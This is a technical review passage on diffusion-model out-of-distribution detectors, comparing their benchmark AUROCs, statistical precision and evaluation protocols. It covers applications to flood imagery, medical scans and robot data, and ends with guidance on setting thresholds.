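CIFAR-100 against faces is the worst pair for both EigenScore and DUO. EigenScore's AUROC of 0.427 is worse than guessing, which means it tends to rank the faces as more familiar than the CIFAR-100 images. DUO's 0.544 is hardly better than guessing. DiffPath reaches 0.887, although its model was trained on faces, which are the OOD images here. It can still separate the two sets because it compares its statistics with those of the ID images and does not assume that OOD images have larger values.

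### Settings chosen with OOD images

Shoushtari and colleagues originally reported an average AUROC of 0.869 for EigenScore (the 12 AUROCs in their table average 0.867). They chose the noise levels and the way of combining noise draws separately for each pair of ID and OOD datasets, using 500 images from each dataset. They then tested on different images from the same OOD dataset.

EigenScore's noise settings vary a great deal between pairs of datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it used steps 100, 150 and 200 of the noise schedule against CIFAR-100, only step 150 against SVHN and only step 100 against faces. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it used steps 450 and 500 against faces. With SVHN as the ID data, it used between eight and ten steps. A hospital can't choose a different setting for each kind of unfamiliar image, because it has to choose one before it knows which images will arrive.

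With one fixed setting for all pairs, the average is 0.834, and almost two thirds of the drop comes from CIFAR-100 against faces. The first table's 0.838 is close to this average. It probably doesn't come from a new run by Javid and colleagues, since nine of the 12 AUROCs behind it had appeared unchanged six months earlier in another paper, which attributes them to previous work. Tuning matters even more for near-OOD detection. EigenScore averages 0.849 over the four near-OOD pairs with tuned settings and 0.794 with the default ones, while DUO reaches 0.835 without using any OOD images.

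The fixed setting uses five noise levels, 20 noise draws and three eigenvalues. Shoushtari and colleagues varied these one at a time:

| EigenScore setting | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fixed setting | 0.834 |
| 7 noise levels | 0.823 |
| 10 noise levels | 0.808 |
| 5 noise draws | 0.832 |
| 2 eigenvalues | 0.838 |
| 1 eigenvalue | 0.840 |

The EigenScore paper describes marginal improvements from using more noise levels, but its averages fall as levels are added. Using fewer noise draws or fewer eigenvalues barely reduces detection performance. Going from 20 draws to five and from three eigenvalues to one would cut network evaluations by a factor of 12, from 7,000 to fewer than 600. The paper does not test the two changes together, so the combination would need checking before use. The number of eigenvalues also affects which shifts EigenScore detects. Keeping only the largest raises the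 AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN from 0.648 to 0.713 but lowers it for CIFAR-10 against faces from 0.866 to 0.830.

DUO's average AUROC also rose, from 0.897 to 0.920, when Javid and colleagues let a variant choose its layer and noise levels using one extra OOD dataset. They see this as evidence that better selection could still improve the detector. But the extra dataset was faces for three of the models and CIFAR-10 for the face model, so in four of the 12 pairs the detector was tested on the same dataset that had guided its selection. All of the improvement comes from those four pairs. CIFAR-100 against faces, for example, rises from 0.544 to 0.769. On the other eight pairs the AUROC falls by 0.002 on average, so there is no sign that the extra dataset helped DUO detect other kinds of OOD images.

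### How precise the AUROCs are

An AUROC measured on 500 ID and 500 OOD images averages over 250,000 pairs of images. If those pairs were independent, an AUROC of 0.87 would have a standard error of only 0.0007. But each image appears in 500 pairs, so one unusual image affects all of them at once. For $n$ OOD images, $m$ ID images and a true AUROC of $A$, the standard error is given by

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (m-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{nm} .$$

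Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random OOD images both score above the same ID image, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one OOD image scores above two random ID images. A common approximation, which assumes exponentially distributed scores, is $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For $A = 0.87$, this gives $Q_1 = 0.770$ and $Q_2 = 0.810$. With $n = m = 500$, the standard error is about 0.011, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.89.

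The standard error grows as the AUROC approaches chance, to about 0.017 at 0.65 and 0.018 at 0.5. The differences between EigenScore and DUO are therefore meaningless both on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (0.880 and 0.876) and on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 (0.642 and 0.657). EigenScore's 0.427 for CIFAR-100 against faces is a real inversion, since it is four standard errors below 0.5.

Averages over 12 pairs are more precise than results for single pairs. If the errors in different pairs were independent, DUO's average would have a standard error of about 0.003. The actual standard error is probably somewhat larger, because pairs with the same ID dataset can share ID images. When Javid and colleagues repeated their evaluation with five random seeds, the average had a standard deviation of 0.005. DUO's lead of 0.059 over EigenScore is far larger than either figure.

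Testing on 10,000 images from each dataset would reduce the standard error of an AUROC of 0.87 to below 0.003. A fast detector could do this easily, but EigenScore would take more than two days to score the 20,000 images one at a time. More images would also not reduce the largest uncertainty, which comes from the choice of datasets. DUO's AUROC ranges from 0.544 to 1.000 depending on the pair, and the four datasets were not chosen as a representative sample of the shifts a detector will encounter.

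### The same detector in different papers

*Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) collects results for several of these detectors from earlier papers. Nine of its dataset pairs also appear in the comparison by Javid and colleagues. These pairs use CIFAR-10, SVHN or faces as ID data, and one of the other two or CIFAR-100 as OOD data. The two sets of results differ so much that the ranking of the detectors changes.

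| Detector | Nine pairs, earlier papers | Nine pairs, Javid and colleagues | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, earlier papers | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPath | 0.918 | 0.813 | 0.910 | 0.729 |
| GEPC | 0.908 | 0.856 | 0.842 | 0.750 |
| SCOPED | 0.893 | 0.803 | 0.814 | 0.658 |
| LMD | 0.868 | 0.816 | 0.992 | 0.821 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.742 | 0.886 | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| Likelihood | 0.652 | 0.618 | 0.091 | 0.545 |
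| Complexity correction | 0.459 | 0.613 | 0.921 | 0.540 |

DDPM-OOD moves from fifth place to first, and DiffPath from first to fourth. On the same nine pairs, EigenScore averages 0.925 and DUO 0.969. EigenScore leads DiffPath by 0.112 in one set of results and by 0.007 in the other. The choice of pairs also affects EigenScore's average, which rises from 0.838 to 0.925 because these nine leave out CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data.

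The likelihood results from Shoushtari and colleagues, which Javid and colleagues reuse, are particularly hard to explain. In these results, the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 is 0.635, whereas Heng and colleagues measured 0.990. For faces, the AUROC is 0.507 against CIFAR-10 but 0.671 against CIFAR-100, although the two OOD datasets look alike and the other diffusion-based detectors give them similar AUROCs. Neither difference can be sampling error. The complexity correction changes no AUROC in these results by more than 0.02, possibly because a mismatch of units gave the file size almost no weight. In the earlier results, the correction changes one AUROC from 0.091 to 0.921. The average of 0.584 is therefore a poor estimate of how well a likelihood score can perform, though the score also performs badly in the earlier results.

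Those earlier results also confirm that correcting for complexity fixes the inversion when the OOD images are simpler than the training data but can create it when they are more detailed. With SVHN as the ID dataset, subtracting the file size lowers the likelihood score's AUROC from 0.990 to 0.080 against CIFAR-10 and from 0.999 to 0.028 against faces.

### A protocol with shared models

Rouzoumka and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to factors other than the detection scores. One paper may use a better diffusion model than another, add a different amount of noise, or allow more network evaluations per image. Their "mutualized backbone-equated" protocol keeps these factors the same for every detector. The backbone is the frozen diffusion model from which the detector takes its measurements.

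All detectors use the same model, image preprocessing and test images. To match the noise, the protocol uses the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. For a noisy image $\alpha x + \beta z$, this is

$$\lambda = \log\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta^2} = -2\log\sigma ,$$

where $\sigma = \beta/\alpha$ is the noise level. This is necessary because step 100 can mean different amounts of noise in two models. A model with numbered steps uses the step whose $\lambda$ is closest to the requested value. The protocol also counts the network evaluations, which papers can do very differently. Rouzoumka and colleagues list 300 for EigenScore, while Javid and colleagues list 7,000. The lower number equals five noise levels times 20 draws times three eigenvalues, which would leave out the repeated iterations needed to find each eigenvalue.

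The tests use CIFAR-10, SVHN and faces as ID data and add CIFAR-100 and a dataset of textures as OOD data. This also makes 12 pairs, but they differ from those in the standard benchmark, so the averages are not comparable. A single model serves all three ID datasets, and the detector learns what is normal from a set of ID images. Rouzoumka and colleagues repeated the tests with four models: the older improved-diffusion and the newer EDM, each trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on faces. The table gives the average AUROCs.

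| Detector | Evaluations per image | CIFAR-10 model, older type | CIFAR-10 model, EDM | Face model, older type | Face model, EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | 10 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.776 |
| DDPM-OOD | 364 | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.575 |
| GEPC | 8 | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.745 |
| CFS, one layer | 1 | 0.886 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
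| CFS, two layers | 1 | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.928 |

MSMA fits a density to the size of the predicted noise at ten noise levels. Rouzoumka and colleagues propose a new detector, CFS.

The choice of model affects the scores. GEPC gains 0.158 when the EDM model replaces the older one, although both were trained on CIFAR-10. On the single pair CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DiffPath reaches 0.952 with the older face model and 0.817 with the EDM face model. This difference could explain much of the gap between DiffPath's results in different papers. More computation barely changes the older detectors' scores. With the EDM model trained on CIFAR-10, MSMA and DiffPath both score between 0.77 and 0.80 whether they use two evaluations or eight.

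The protocol does not show which of the established detectors is best. Its version of DDPM-OOD uses only squared error and omits LPIPS, so its AUROC of 0.124 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN (with the EDM model trained on CIFAR-10) reproduces the familiar inversion of squared error and is weak evidence about the original method. EigenScore and SCOPED, the detectors built most directly on the posterior covariance, have no results under this protocol, which is the strictest. Rouzoumka and colleagues could not produce a suitable controlled run of SCOPED, and they found that EigenScore needed much more compute and that some of its public models were unreliable. They also adapted the competing methods themselves, although one of these, *GEPC*, is their own earlier work.

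### Canonical Feature Snapshots

CFS, short for Canonical Feature Snapshots, asks how much a detector can learn from a single run of the network. It works as follows:

1. Add a small amount of noise to the image and run the denoiser once.
2. Record the activations of a late layer in the decoder and, in the two-layer version, also of a deep layer in the encoder, the half of the network that condenses the image.
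3. For each channel of a layer, compute the mean and standard deviation over the image.
4. Subtract the ID average from each of these numbers, square the result and divide it by the ID variance.
5. Average the results within each layer and then over the layers.

The detection score is close to 1 for typical ID images and higher for images with unusual activations. CFS selects layers whose activations differ strongly between ID images but change little when the same image receives different noise. This selection requires no OOD data. The statistics in step 4 need little data, since 100 ID images gave an average AUROC within 0.002 of the full set's.

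CFS has the highest average with all four models and uses at most an eighth as many network evaluations as its competitors. It also does better on difficult pairs. Rouzoumka and colleagues took the lowest AUROC for each ID dataset and averaged the three values. With the EDM model trained on CIFAR-10, this average was 0.814 for the two-layer version of CFS and 0.689 for MSMA, the best of the others. Replacing the simple average in steps 4 and 5 with a nearest-neighbour distance raised the CFS figure to 0.904.

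CFS needs low noise. At high noise, the two-layer version falls to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.497 for the older model. The second layer matters less than the noise level. A theorem in the paper shows that adding the encoder layer can't reduce the separation between ID and OOD data if the features are Gaussian and the score accounts for correlations between them. CFS ignores these correlations, so a second layer can make it slightly worse, as it does with the EDM model trained on CIFAR-10.

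The clearest evidence that inner layers contain more information than the output comes from a test with a transformer-based diffusion model. Rouzoumka and colleagues ran it once per image at $\sigma \approx 0.08$, or about ten grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The reconstruction error had an average AUROC of 0.778, while the activations of a late layer had 0.891. The model and noise level were the same, so neither can explain the difference. Javid and colleagues likewise found that sensitivity is more informative inside the network than at its output.

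CFS is weaker when the ID data are varied. With the EDM model trained on CIFAR-10, the two-layer version reaches only 0.665 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and is slightly worse than chance for CIFAR-10 against faces, at 0.468. The result for faces rises to 0.957 with the EDM model trained on those faces, so a benchmark result can depend on whether the model was trained on the OOD data.

Javid and colleagues did not include CFS in their comparison, so only published results can be compared. On the nine shared pairs, CFS with a model trained on ImageNet averages 0.950 and DUO averages 0.969. The difference comes from CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where CFS scores 0.629 and DUO scores 0.876. On the other eight pairs, CFS averages 0.990 and DUO 0.980, although CFS uses one network evaluation and DUO uses 197. The models differ, so these figures are only a rough guide, but CFS seems worth trying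 first when the expected shifts are large, and DUO seems better suited to cases where new inputs closely resemble the training data.

### Detectors that use labels

If the ID images are labelled, other methods are available, and OpenOOD v1.5 is the usual benchmark for them. Most of its reference methods use a classifier trained on labelled ID images, whereas the 12-pair benchmark assumes the images have no labels. OpenOOD also reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, so that good results on easy pairs don't obscure poor results on difficult ones.

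In the comparison by Järve and colleagues, the best method that uses labels scored 0.906 on near-OOD data (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet), with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. On those datasets, DUO averages 0.914 and EigenScore, with default settings, averages 0.890, so detectors without labels seem to come close to those with labels on these small images. This comparison is rough because the test images and the resizing differ, and resizing may have inflated DUO's Tiny ImageNet result. DUO scores 0.876 on CIFAR-100 alone.

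Diffusion-based detectors have more difficulty when the ID dataset is larger and more varied. Rouzoumka and colleagues tested CFS, MSMA and DiffPath on ImageNet-200 with a single diffusion model. CFS clearly outperformed the other two on textures, but all three had difficulty with the near-OOD datasets. On ImageNet-200, nearest-neighbour distances in the features of a classifier trained with labels separated far-OOD data well.

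## Failures under shifts met in use

Most of the comparisons so far use 32-by-32-pixel photographs and OOD datasets that researchers picked for convenience. A detector in use has to handle larger images and changes that nobody selected, such as a flood or a patient with an unusual implant.

### Larger and more varied images

Javid and colleagues ran two tests on larger images. In the first, the ID data are human faces at 256 by 256 pixels (FFHQ), and the OOD data are animal faces or microscope images. In the second, the ID data are ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which show a very wide range of objects, and the OOD data are house numbers (SVHN) or textures. The table gives the AUROCs. DiffPathV2 is the successor to DiffPath by Abdi and colleagues.

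| Detector | Faces, animal faces | Faces, microscopy | ImageNet-64, SVHN | ImageNet-64, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | – | – | 0.208 | 0.570 |
| LMD | 0.485 | 0.552 | 0.901 | 0.486 |
| GEPC | 0.818 | 0.834 | – | – |
| DiffPath | 0.593 | 0.998 | 0.753 | 0.699 |
| DiffPathV2 | – | – | 0.547 | 0.860 |
| EigenScore | 0.532 | 0.899 | 0.755 | 0.709 |
| DUO | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.952 | 0.813 |

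EigenScore can hardly tell animal faces from human ones, while DUO separates them almost perfectly. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data, EigenScore averages 0.732 and DUO 0.882. EigenScore's result on animal faces contradicts Shoushtari and colleagues' claim that posterior covariance is a consistent marker of distribution shift, at least for the covariance as EigenScore estimates it.

Inaccurate eigenvalues are an unlikely cause, because DUO makes a far rougher estimate than EigenScore, using eight random directions in a space of 196,608 dimensions. The layer that DUO measures probably matters more. When Javid and colleagues varied the layer in the face model, the early and middle blocks of the decoder gave the best results. The late blocks and the output, which is all that EigenScore measures, were less reliable.

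EigenScore's noise levels may also have been too low for large images. Shrinking an image from 256 pixels wide to 32 averages each block of 64 pixels into one, which divides the noise by eight, so the same $\sigma$ hides much less of a large image than of a small one. DUO chose new noise levels for large images, from a range that extended higher than the one for small images. If EigenScore kept the levels that suited small images, it used too little noise.

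EigenScore also performs poorly on textures at 32 by 32 pixels, so image size is not the whole explanation. Its AUROC there is 0.756 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 0.627 with CIFAR-100, while DUO reaches 0.947 and 0.832. EigenScore is slightly better than DUO on LSUN and iSUN, two collections of indoor and outdoor scenes.

These results come from two OOD datasets for each model, and most of the datasets are easy for a person to recognise as OOD. Neither test includes a near-OOD case at high resolution, such as human faces from a different camera. The house-number images must also be enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels, and the resulting blur may make them easier to detect. DUO's result of 0.999 is good evidence that it works on large images, but weak evidence that it would detect images from a new scanner.

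### Satellite images before and after floods

Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, tested detectors on flooding, a change that people want to find. They used satellite images of Germany and East Louisiana from before and after floods, cut into 256-by-256-pixel patches. For each region, they trained a diffusion model on the pre-flood images, without labels.

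The ODEED detector follows the probability-flow ODE from the image up to a chosen noise level and then back down. Its detection score is the distance between the original and reconstructed images, measured as squared error or LPIPS. An exact solver would return every image unchanged, in-distribution or not, because it would follow the same path in both directions. The error therefore comes from the solver's limited number of steps (20, or 5 at low noise), and it should be larger where the path bends sharply. This makes ODEED more similar to DiffPath than to methods that add random noise.

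The table compares it with applying the denoiser once to a noised image, and with nearest-neighbour distances (KNN) in the features of a network trained to outline roads and buildings. The figures are AUROCs, and each column names the region whose images count as ID.

| Detector | After the flood, Germany | After the flood, Louisiana | Visible flooding, Germany | Visible flooding, Louisiana | Other region, Germany | Other region, Louisiana |
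|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODEED, LPIPS | 0.879 | 0.945 | 0.753 | 0.641 | 0.543 | 0.683 |
| ODEED, squared error | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.836 | 0.869 | 0.412 | 0.609 |
| One denoising step, LPIPS | 0.745 | 0.909 | 0.605 | 0.768 | 0.796 | 0.821 |
| One denoising step, squared error | 0.288 | 0.422 | 0.685 | 0.734 | 0.863 | 0.335 |
| KNN | 0.519 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.543 | 0.936 | 0.809 |

No method in the table does well on every kind of change. ODEED with LPIPS is best at telling images taken after the flood from those taken before, probably because the whole picture looks different on another date. Squared error works better for patches with visible flooding. Le Bellier and Audebert suggest that this is because a flood changes only part of the picture. The best noise level also depends on the kind of change, and they tuned it on a validation set. An operator who doesn't know which change to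 expect could easily choose the wrong combination of error measure and noise level.

ODEED largely fails to detect images from the other region. For the single denoising step with squared error, the AUROC is 0.863 when Germany is the in-distribution region and 0.335 when Louisiana is. This would follow if the German landscape is easier to denoise. The same reversal occurs between CIFAR-10 and house numbers, and is evidently not confined to such artificial benchmarks.

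The flooding results are also less precise than they look. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the published error rates are almost all multiples of 1/15 for Germany and 1/35 for Louisiana, so the test sets probably contain only about 15 and 35 flooded patches. With 15 patches, the standard error of the 0.836 is about 0.06. The labels are also imperfect, because a patch counts as flooded only if the water reaches a road or a building.

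When Le Bellier and Audebert swapped the two models, so that each scored the region it had not seen in training, ODEED with LPIPS still separated images from before and after the flood, with AUROCs of 0.840 and 0.946. But the scores shifted for both ID and OOD images, so a threshold set in one region would be wrong in the other, a problem that AUROC does not measure.

A simpler experiment on clouds shows why a trivial baseline is worth including. A diffusion model trained on cloud-free images detected cloudy ones with an AUROC of 0.851, while average image brightness reached 0.883. But the diffusion model had a lower error at the 95% threshold, 29.1% against 41.6% for brightness.

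### Medical images with unseen diseases and implants

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* adapts DiffPath to medical images. The adapted version takes five steps along the path and reduces the predicted noise to one number. The paper tests it on six datasets, once with classes or diseases missing from the training data and once with images of another type. The average AUROC was 0.833 for the missing classes or diseases and 0.937 for the other image types.

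Individual results vary widely around the averages. With microscope images of kidney tissue as the ID data, the detector recognised other image types almost perfectly (0.999) but reached only 0.646 for unseen cell classes. In about one of three pairs, it scored the familiar cell as more unusual than the unfamiliar one. With the COVID-19 dataset, it did better on the unseen disease (0.893) than on other image types (0.707). A detector's success on obviously different images is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will detect a new disease.

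Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) study a setting closer to clinical use in *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*. Their diffusion model takes a CT scan made without contrast agent and generates the scan that the agent would have produced, and an outline of the channel that blood flows through in the aorta. They trained it on patients from Oxford and tested it on 61 patients from hospitals in five countries, with different scanners and protocols. Eighteen had stents, which did not appear in the training data.

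One of the uncertainty measures is the variance at each pixel across 400 outputs generated from different starting noise. Its average over the image is the trace of a posterior covariance divided by the number of pixels, with the posterior conditioned on the plain CT scan instead of the noisy input. The measure is therefore closely related to the covariance scores, but it is computed from samples instead of derivatives. The image average separated slices with stents from slices without them with an AUROC of 0.79. Using the highest local average raised this to 0.85, as expected for a small foreign object. A nearest-neighbour detector on image features reached only 0.43 to 0.44.

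These figures are less certain than 5,950 independent slices would make them, because slices from one patient resemble one another and only 18 patients had stents. Ou and colleagues had also removed scans that failed a quality check, and a detector used in a hospital would receive some scans like these.

The second test matters more for safety because it checks whether the uncertainty measures detect wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs. On held-out Oxford patients, most of the measures detected severe errors in the outline with an AUROC above 0.9, but they were much weaker at ranking outputs that were already good. For the patients from other hospitals, the AUROC of the most consistent measure, which randomly switches off parts of the network, mostly stayed above 0.8. In the examples with stents, the uncertainty was concentrated where the generated anatomy was wrong, which was not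 always on the stent.

Neither study measures whether the detector can tell one scanner from another. The patients with and without stents all came from the outside hospitals, so a general rise in uncertainty at those hospitals would not show up in the AUROC. No one has yet directly tested whether the detector can catch the change that went unnoticed in the Swiss mammography programme.

### Robot trajectories and mixed training data

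Robot-control data let researchers test detectors on training sets of known quality. The D4RL collection contains recordings of simulated robots run by an untrained controller that acts at random, a partly trained "medium" controller, and an expert. A fourth set, "medium-replay", holds everything the medium controller did while it was learning. Javid and colleagues used DUO to score short stretches of movement with diffusion models that other researchers had trained on medium or medium-replay data.

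| Robot | ID data | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Medium | 0.999 | – | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-replay | 0.997 | 0.513 | – | 0.999 |
| Hopper | Medium | 1.000 | – | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Hopper | Medium-replay | 1.000 | 0.579 | – | 0.998 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 1.000 | – | 0.940 | 0.993 |
| Walker2d | Medium-replay | 1.000 | 0.516 | – | 0.882 |

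DUO detects random movement almost perfectly, whichever model it uses. It also detects medium-replay data when the ID data are medium. But when the ID data are medium-replay, its detection of medium data is close to chance, because medium-replay data contain movements much like those of the medium controller.

A short calculation shows how far such an overlap can explain the result. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the ID data comes from the very distribution that the detector should flag. Against that part of the ID data, any detector has an AUROC of 0.5. If $a$ is its AUROC against the rest, the total is

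$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2} .$$

Even if half of the medium-replay data were indistinguishable from medium data, a detector could still reach an AUROC of 0.75. DUO's 0.51 to 0.58 is far below that, so DUO must also fail to rank medium movements above much of the other half. This is plausible because that half includes an early learner's clumsy and exploratory movements, which may look stranger than anything the medium controller does.

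It is debatable whether DUO should raise an alarm here. A single medium movement is an ordinary sample of the mixed data. Only a long run of medium movements, with no others, would show that something had changed, and detecting such a run requires a test on batches.

Mixed training data can weaken a detector even when they contain none of the OOD inputs. Barkley and colleagues found that, for two of three robots, SCOPED did worse with models trained on medium-replay data than with other models, although these data are the most diverse. They suggest that noisy, inconsistent movements blur the boundary of the ID data, while an expert's movements cover a wide range coherently. The study of diffusion trajectories found a similar pattern with medical images. For unseen classes of blood cell, the AUROC was 0.886 with a model trained on blood cells and 0.896 with one trained on a larger set of tissue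 images. It fell to 0.775 when the training set pooled all the colour datasets, and to 0.597 with ordinary photographs from ImageNet. A hospital with archives from several departments should therefore compare separate models with a pooled one before choosing between them.

Training data can be contaminated with the fault that the detector is supposed to find, for instance because a damaged sensor went unnoticed for months. In the earlier example with training groups at −3 and 3, contamination can be represented by a third group of the same width at 0. At $\sigma = 1$, 2% contamination lowers the posterior variance at a noisy input of 0 from 2.75 to 2.39, and 10% lowers it to 1.60. An ordinary input has about 0.50, so the input at 0 still stands out. Contamination is more harmful at lower noise. At $\sigma = 0.5$, 10% contamination lowers the variance from 0.56 to 0.27, which is close to the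 0.20 of an ordinary input. Rare faults in the training data may thus do little damage, but the model learns a recurring fault as part of the normal data.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

A detection score measures how unusual an input is for the diffusion model, which may be unrelated to whether the diagnostic algorithm will make a mistake. In experiments by Barkley and colleagues, SCOPED perfectly separated the movements of controllers that were trained for the same task and differed only in the random numbers used during training. This is a statistical success, but each detection would probably be a false alarm for someone who only wants to know whether the robot can do its job.

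Failing to flag an unfamiliar input is the more dangerous error. The detector that scored 0.999 on other image types and 0.646 on unseen kidney cells would reliably flag a misfiled X-ray, which a technician would notice anyway, but would miss many of the unfamiliar cells.

A harmless change to an image can raise the reconstruction error more than a lesion does. Suppose every pixel in a million-pixel mammogram becomes one grey level brighter. The total squared difference from the original is 1,000,000, while a lesion that changes 1,000 pixels by 20 grey levels each gives 400,000. If the denoiser removed both changes completely, the brightness shift would add more than twice as much to the reconstruction error as the lesion. Scoring small regions separately helps, and in the stent experiment the highest local average beat the overall average for all six uncertainty measures. But a harmless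 marker or scratch is also more likely to raise a local score.

Better density estimation does not remove the difficulty. Li and colleagues give the example of a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each breed of dog is a hundred times rarer than each breed of cat, so a model that learns the breeds correctly will rate nearly every dog as more unusual than any cat. This distinction is irrelevant to a user who wants to detect other animals, so the user has to specify which differences matter.

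### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues argue more generally that a classifier learns only to tell its training classes apart, so its confidence and features may not reveal an unfamiliar input. To measure what the features lack, they trained a simple classifier on examples of both ID and OOD features to tell the two apart. On a difficult set of unseen ImageNet classes, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 even when the features came from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. They interpret the gap from a perfect score as error that no detector using those features can avoid.

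A second problem arises even when the features contain the information needed to detect OOD inputs. Restricting a distance-based detector to the most useful feature directions raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but the directions that helped with one OOD dataset made the detector worse on others. Choosing the directions therefore requires knowing which OOD inputs to expect.

Diffusion models have no class labels, so this part of the argument does not apply to them directly. Li and colleagues object to generative models because they supply only the denominator of the optimal ratio, $p_{\text{OOD}}(x)/p_{\text{ID}}(x)$. In their example, the ID data are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data have mean 2 and the same variance. The correct ID density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly places the ID data far to the left gives 0.921, the best possible value,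 because its outlier score rises with $x$.

The example is correct, but its result depends on the direction of the shift. If the OOD data have mean −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC falls to 0.079, while the correct density still gives 0.855. An accurate model of the ID data is rarely the best detector for any one shift, but here it is the safer choice when the direction is unknown.

Li and colleagues also tested a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet. With the denoising loss as the detection score, the model failed badly on textures, which it often reconstructed accurately, and did reasonably well on wildlife photographs. They did not test covariance or inner-layer sensitivity. DUO's 0.813 for textures against ImageNet-64 suggests that a diffusion model can contain information that its loss does not capture, although the models and image sizes differ. The logical objection still applies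 to these scores, because even an input far from the training data can have an ordinary posterior covariance.

In response to this critique, Barkley and colleagues propose supplying the missing half of the ratio by having SCOPED use a model trained on a broad dataset alongside the ID data. This gives the detector some knowledge of other images, but its final step still fits a density to ID images alone. Training on explicit OOD examples can also fail. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the OOD class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

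The critique is strongest against using a detector in place of a robust model. If a model can learn to read images from a new hospital correctly, an alarm on each of them is a nuisance. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, training a classifier to be unsure about outliers lowered its accuracy on changed images of familiar objects by more than ten percentage points. A separate diffusion model at least avoids this loss of accuracy, because it leaves the classifier unchanged.

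In some tasks, people are also looking for the unusual inputs themselves. Le Bellier and Audebert mention watching for disasters and removing images with clouds or sensor faults from new datasets. For these purposes, it doesn't matter whether a classifier would have made a mistake. The mammography programme is similar. An alarm on the Philips images could not have shown that the algorithm was missing cancers, but it would have given the radiologists a reason to check.

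### Inputs altered to look normal

In all these tests, the OOD inputs came from nature, ordinary equipment or a controller that was not designed to evade the detector. In fraud or sabotage, someone can search for the version of an altered image with the lowest detection score. AUROC measures only average performance over natural images, so it doesn't predict whether the detector would catch that version. The search is easier because most of the scores are smooth functions of the image and their blind spots are publicly known. Adding random noise before scoring makes the search harder but doesn't guarantee detection. Combining several scores forces the attacker to evade all of them at once, though scores from the same network may share a weakness.

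A detector meant to catch deliberately altered images needs testing by people who know how it works and are trying to defeat it. Where such attacks are a real threat, controls on who can submit or change an image are more dependable than a detector, because they do not rely on the altered image looking unusual.

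## Choosing a threshold and running the detector

To use any of these scores, a hospital has to choose a threshold for turning the score into a decision, usually with only in-distribution (ID) images. The order of the steps matters because an image used to choose a setting can't then be used to test it fairly.

1. Set aside ID images that are not in the diffusion model's training set, and divide them by patient into a settings group and a threshold group.
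2. Use the settings group to choose the layer and the noise levels.
3. On the same group, compute the mean and standard deviation of the score at each noise level, and use them to standardise the scores before adding them up.
4. Freeze the detector, score the threshold group and set the threshold at the chosen false-alarm rate.
5. Measure how many inputs the frozen detector catches under several shifts that played no part in the earlier steps.

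Javid and colleagues used one sample of 500 ID images for every choice in DUO. That is reasonable for comparing AUROCs, which need no threshold. A threshold should be set on separate ID images, because a detector tends to give lower outlier scores to the images used to develop it than to new ones. Reusing those images makes the threshold too low, so the detector flags too many new ID images.

### Choosing settings without OOD images

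For step 2, Javid and colleagues pick DUO's layer using the rotated and flipped copies described earlier. They average each layer's AUROC over all the changes and candidate noise levels.

The stability rule from *GEPC* selects the noise levels. Of five candidates, it keeps the three at which the sensitivity varies least between unaltered in-distribution images, relative to its mean. The reasoning is that a shift of a given size stands out more when in-distribution values vary little.

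A weakness of the rule is that it would choose a score that is the same for every input, because such a score does not vary at all. The posterior covariance is close to such a score at high noise, where it hardly depends on the input. Javid and colleagues therefore exclude high noise levels from the candidates, but the result can then depend on the cutoff they choose. In both of their tests on larger images, the rule kept the three noisiest of the five candidates. Rouzoumka and colleagues' rule for choosing CFS layers avoids this problem because it ranks a layer low if it hardly responds to the image.

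DUO's weight for reconstruction error also comes from the altered copies. Let $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_J$ be the average rise in reconstruction error and in sensitivity on the copies, in ID standard deviations, and let $\rho$ be the correlation of the two scores on ID images. The weight is

$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta_R - \rho\,\Delta_J}{(1-\rho)(\Delta_R + \Delta_J)} .$$

For CIFAR-10, the rises are 0.44 and 2.63 and the correlation is −0.10, which gives a weight of 0.21. This weight puts the average OOD score as far as possible from the ID average if real OOD images shift the two scores in the same proportions as the copies do. Images of house numbers don't, because they lower the reconstruction error of a CIFAR-10 model, while the copies raise it.

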